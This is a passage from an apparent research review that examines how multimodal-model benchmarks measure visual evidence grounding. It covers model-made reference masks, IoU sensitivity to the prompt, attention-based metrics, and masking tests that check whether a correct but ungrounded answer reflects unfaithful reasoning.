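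Kaniyar Narayana Iyengar and colleagues show that models often fail to produce the annotated boxes even when the prompt supplies the correct answer. They conclude that models frequently answer correctly without identifying the evidence, but their experiment can't show this because it doesn't check whether the models could have found the answer themselves.

Part of that failure may come from the instructions. Annotators had selected the smallest sufficient set, but two of the three prompts told models to include too much rather than too little, and every unnecessary box lowers the score. Changing the prompt also greatly changed where models placed the boxes. On charts, for the same questions and answers, the IoU of Claude Opus 4.6's best-matching box averaged 8.6% with one prompt and 35.7% with another.

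### Reference masks made by models

VIGOR takes 18,038 of its masks from existing datasets. Chen and colleagues produced the other 13,395, or 43%, with software:

1. A language model lists visible concepts that the existing datasets don't mark in each picture.
2. Several programs each propose a mask for a concept.
3. Three multimodal models examine the proposals. Each picks the best one or rejects them all.
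4. The mask stays if at least two of the three models pick it.

All three models made the same decision in 18.3% of cases and disagreed in the rest. If they had chosen at random among the five proposals and the option to reject them all, they would have agreed in 2.8% of cases, so the models share some standard.

Three people then rated 500 of the results, and 82.6% of their ratings were positive. Each reviewer accepted between 80% and 91% of the masks that the models had kept. This is reasonable evidence that most of the masks are acceptable. However, the reviewers judged existing masks instead of drawing their own, so someone who would have outlined a whole red coat might also have approved a mask of just its sleeve.

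The machine-made masks in VIGOR are therefore a weaker human reference than annotations made by people, because they rest on people having found most of a sample acceptable. A tested model could score low because its region differs from the one marked by the models that made the mask, even if people would have accepted either region.

Chen and colleagues argue that using similar models as judges and test subjects doesn't make VIGOR circular, because the judges only choose between masks and a mask needs two votes. But one of the programs that propose masks averages the attention maps of three multimodal models, and the judges often chose such attention-based masks for colours, edges and curves. VIGOR then scores other models' attention maps against the chosen masks. Of the 26 models tested, 25 matched the masks for colours, edges and curves better than those for objects, although objects have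 much clearer boundaries. Part of the reason may be that the tested models' attention maps resemble those used to make the masks.

The main measure in VIGOR is average precision, which is 100% if every pixel in the mask receives more attention than every pixel outside it. The best model scored 31.2%, compared with 5.8% for random maps. In the pointing game, the best score was 38.7%, compared with 5.7% for random maps. Models with higher average precision also tended to do better on tests of hallucination, which measure whether a model describes things that aren't in the picture (the correlation was 0.70 across 16 models). This is some evidence that the masks are useful in practice, though better models may simply do better on both.

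Every model read the same captions, which another model had written from the list of annotated concepts, so the scores don't show how models answer questions. Chen and colleagues also averaged attention over all the layers of each network. Attention in the middle layers matched the masks better than attention in the last ones, so a different choice of layers would change the results.

### From a wrong box to unfaithful reasoning

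Li and colleagues call a correct answer with an ungrounded crop "hallucinatory reasoning". This assumes that the model relied on the region it declared or had no sound basis for its answer, but several other explanations are possible.

**The model misplaced the box.** In the question about the hat, Thyme's written reasoning identified the right part of the picture to zoom in on, but its coordinates landed on the background. It still answered correctly. Li and colleagues suggest that it used the wider scene, but it may instead have seen the hat in the full picture and got only the coordinates wrong. Such errors lower IoU more for small boxes. If a 20-by-20-pixel box is off by 10 pixels both horizontally and vertically, its IoU with the correct box is 0.14. The same error with a 200-by-200-pixel box gives 0.82.

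In the VISTAQA benchmark, most general-purpose models describe their evidence in words, and a program called SAM3 turns the description into a mask. On questions with visible evidence, Gemini 3 answered 70.3% correctly, but the masks made from its descriptions had an average overlap of only 13.8% with the annotated evidence. While building the benchmark, Nasr Azadani and colleagues found that SAM3 often failed to pick out a particular object from a text prompt. The low overlap could therefore come from SAM3, from Gemini's descriptions, or from Gemini's failure to find the evidence.

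**The model used another sufficient region.** A bar chart may print a value above a bar and also show it by the bar's height. If the annotators boxed only the printed number, a model that read the height would be using good evidence outside the box.

A model that zooms in on part of an image still has the original image. Without a cropping tool, OpenAI's o3 answered 69% of ViEBench's reasoning questions correctly, and GPT-4o answered 64%. Some ungrounded crops may therefore have had no effect on the answer because the model had already found it.

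**The model relied on prior knowledge.** Nasr Azadani and colleagues mention models that answer "two" when asked how many legs an animal has, although the picture clearly shows three. If the animal had the usual two legs, the same answer would be right, even though the models hadn't used the picture. This explanation supports the suspicion that the model's reasoning is unsound. Multiple-choice questions, such as those in ViEBench, also let models guess.

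An ungrounded crop is therefore a reason to investigate an answer, but it doesn't by itself show that the reasoning was unfaithful. A model can also display the right region and still answer from memory, so Qwen3-VL-32B's high rate of grounded right answers doesn't prove that it succeeds by using the evidence, although Li and colleagues say it does.

Low attention to the evidence is not decisive either. In *Don't Blink*, Raghu and Pandev (2026) had two annotators draw boxes around the evidence for 300 questions from each of three benchmarks. They then tracked the attention of three models that write out their reasoning. Attention to the evidence fell by more than half between the start of the reasoning and the end of the answer in every combination of model and benchmark.

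Some of this drop is expected. A model divides a fixed amount of attention across its whole input, so the picture tends to receive less as the text grows. But in both Qwen models, the evidence received a larger share of the attention that remained on the picture.

The drop was also a useful sign of error on some tasks but not others. Raghu and Pandev withheld a model's confident answers when it had paid little attention to the picture. On MMMU_Pro, which tests expert knowledge, this reduced the error rate among the remaining answers by up to 1.9 percentage points. On MathVista, a set of visual maths problems, it increased the error rate by up to 1.9 points. A model can read the lengths off a diagram early and then calculate without attending to it again, so low attention during the calculation doesn't mean it ignored the diagram.

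### Hiding the evidence or keeping only the evidence

A direct way to test whether a model uses the annotated evidence is to hide the annotated region and measure how the model's answers change. Two recent training methods include versions of this test, but neither uses it to check whether a trained model's answers depend on evidence boxes drawn by humans.

*Faithful-MR1* (2026) describes a method that runs a model on a picture and on a copy with the annotated evidence hidden. At each step of the model's reasoning, it compares the probabilities for the next word:

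D = sum of p × log(p / q)

Here p is a word's probability with the full picture, q is its probability with the evidence hidden, and the sum covers every possible next word. D is zero if hiding the evidence doesn't change these probabilities. During training, the model gets an extra reward if its answer is right and it attends more to the picture at the steps where D is high.

This method raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average score on seven benchmarks from 45.5% to 51.3%, compared with 47.9% for ordinary reinforcement learning on the same data. The gain can't be credited to the hiding test alone, because an earlier training stage also steered attention towards the annotated boxes. Hiding part of an image can also shift a model's word probabilities without changing its answer. For example, hiding a stop sign might change how a model describes the street but not how many cars it counts.

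Roy, Leiter and Eger (2026), in *VISEXMEM*, add a control. Their model checks whether a picture supports a claim such as "there are two dogs". Let s be how strongly it favours "yes" over "no", E the evidence region and R a matched region chosen at random. Training encourages the model to satisfy two conditions:

s(full picture) − s(E hidden) > s(full picture) − s(R hidden)

s(only E visible) > s(only R visible)

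The first condition means the evidence is more necessary than the random region, and the second means it is more sufficient. The random region controls for the effect of the blank patch, which can distort deletion tests. A program locates the evidence in this method, so the conditions don't test human annotations. Roy and colleagues use boxes instead of exact outlines because an outline can give away an object's shape. Hiding an object along its outline raises the same concern, since a dog-shaped hole still suggests a dog.

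Researchers could extend the blanking test for low agreement scores to the correct but ungrounded answers in ViEBench. They would repeat each question without the picture, with the annotated box hidden, and with the model's declared region hidden. As a control, they would hide random regions of the same size. They would also reorder the answer options to expose guesses.

| Without the picture | Annotated box hidden | Declared region hidden | Likely explanation |
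|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | Prior knowledge or a clue in the question |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | The model used the annotated evidence but declared the wrong region |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | The model used the region it declared |
| Wrong | Right | Right | The picture contains enough evidence elsewhere, or in both regions |

In the third case, a person would still have to judge whether the declared region is a sound basis for the answer or a shortcut. In the last case, hiding both regions at once would show whether the evidence lies in one of them or somewhere else.

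Showing a model just the annotated region tests only whether it can interpret the evidence. If it still fails, it can't interpret the evidence or it needs something outside the box. If it succeeds, it may still be unable to find the evidence in the full picture. For example, if the question is about the hat of the child in the yellow shirt, a model that sees only that hat doesn't have to work out which child is wearing the yellow shirt.
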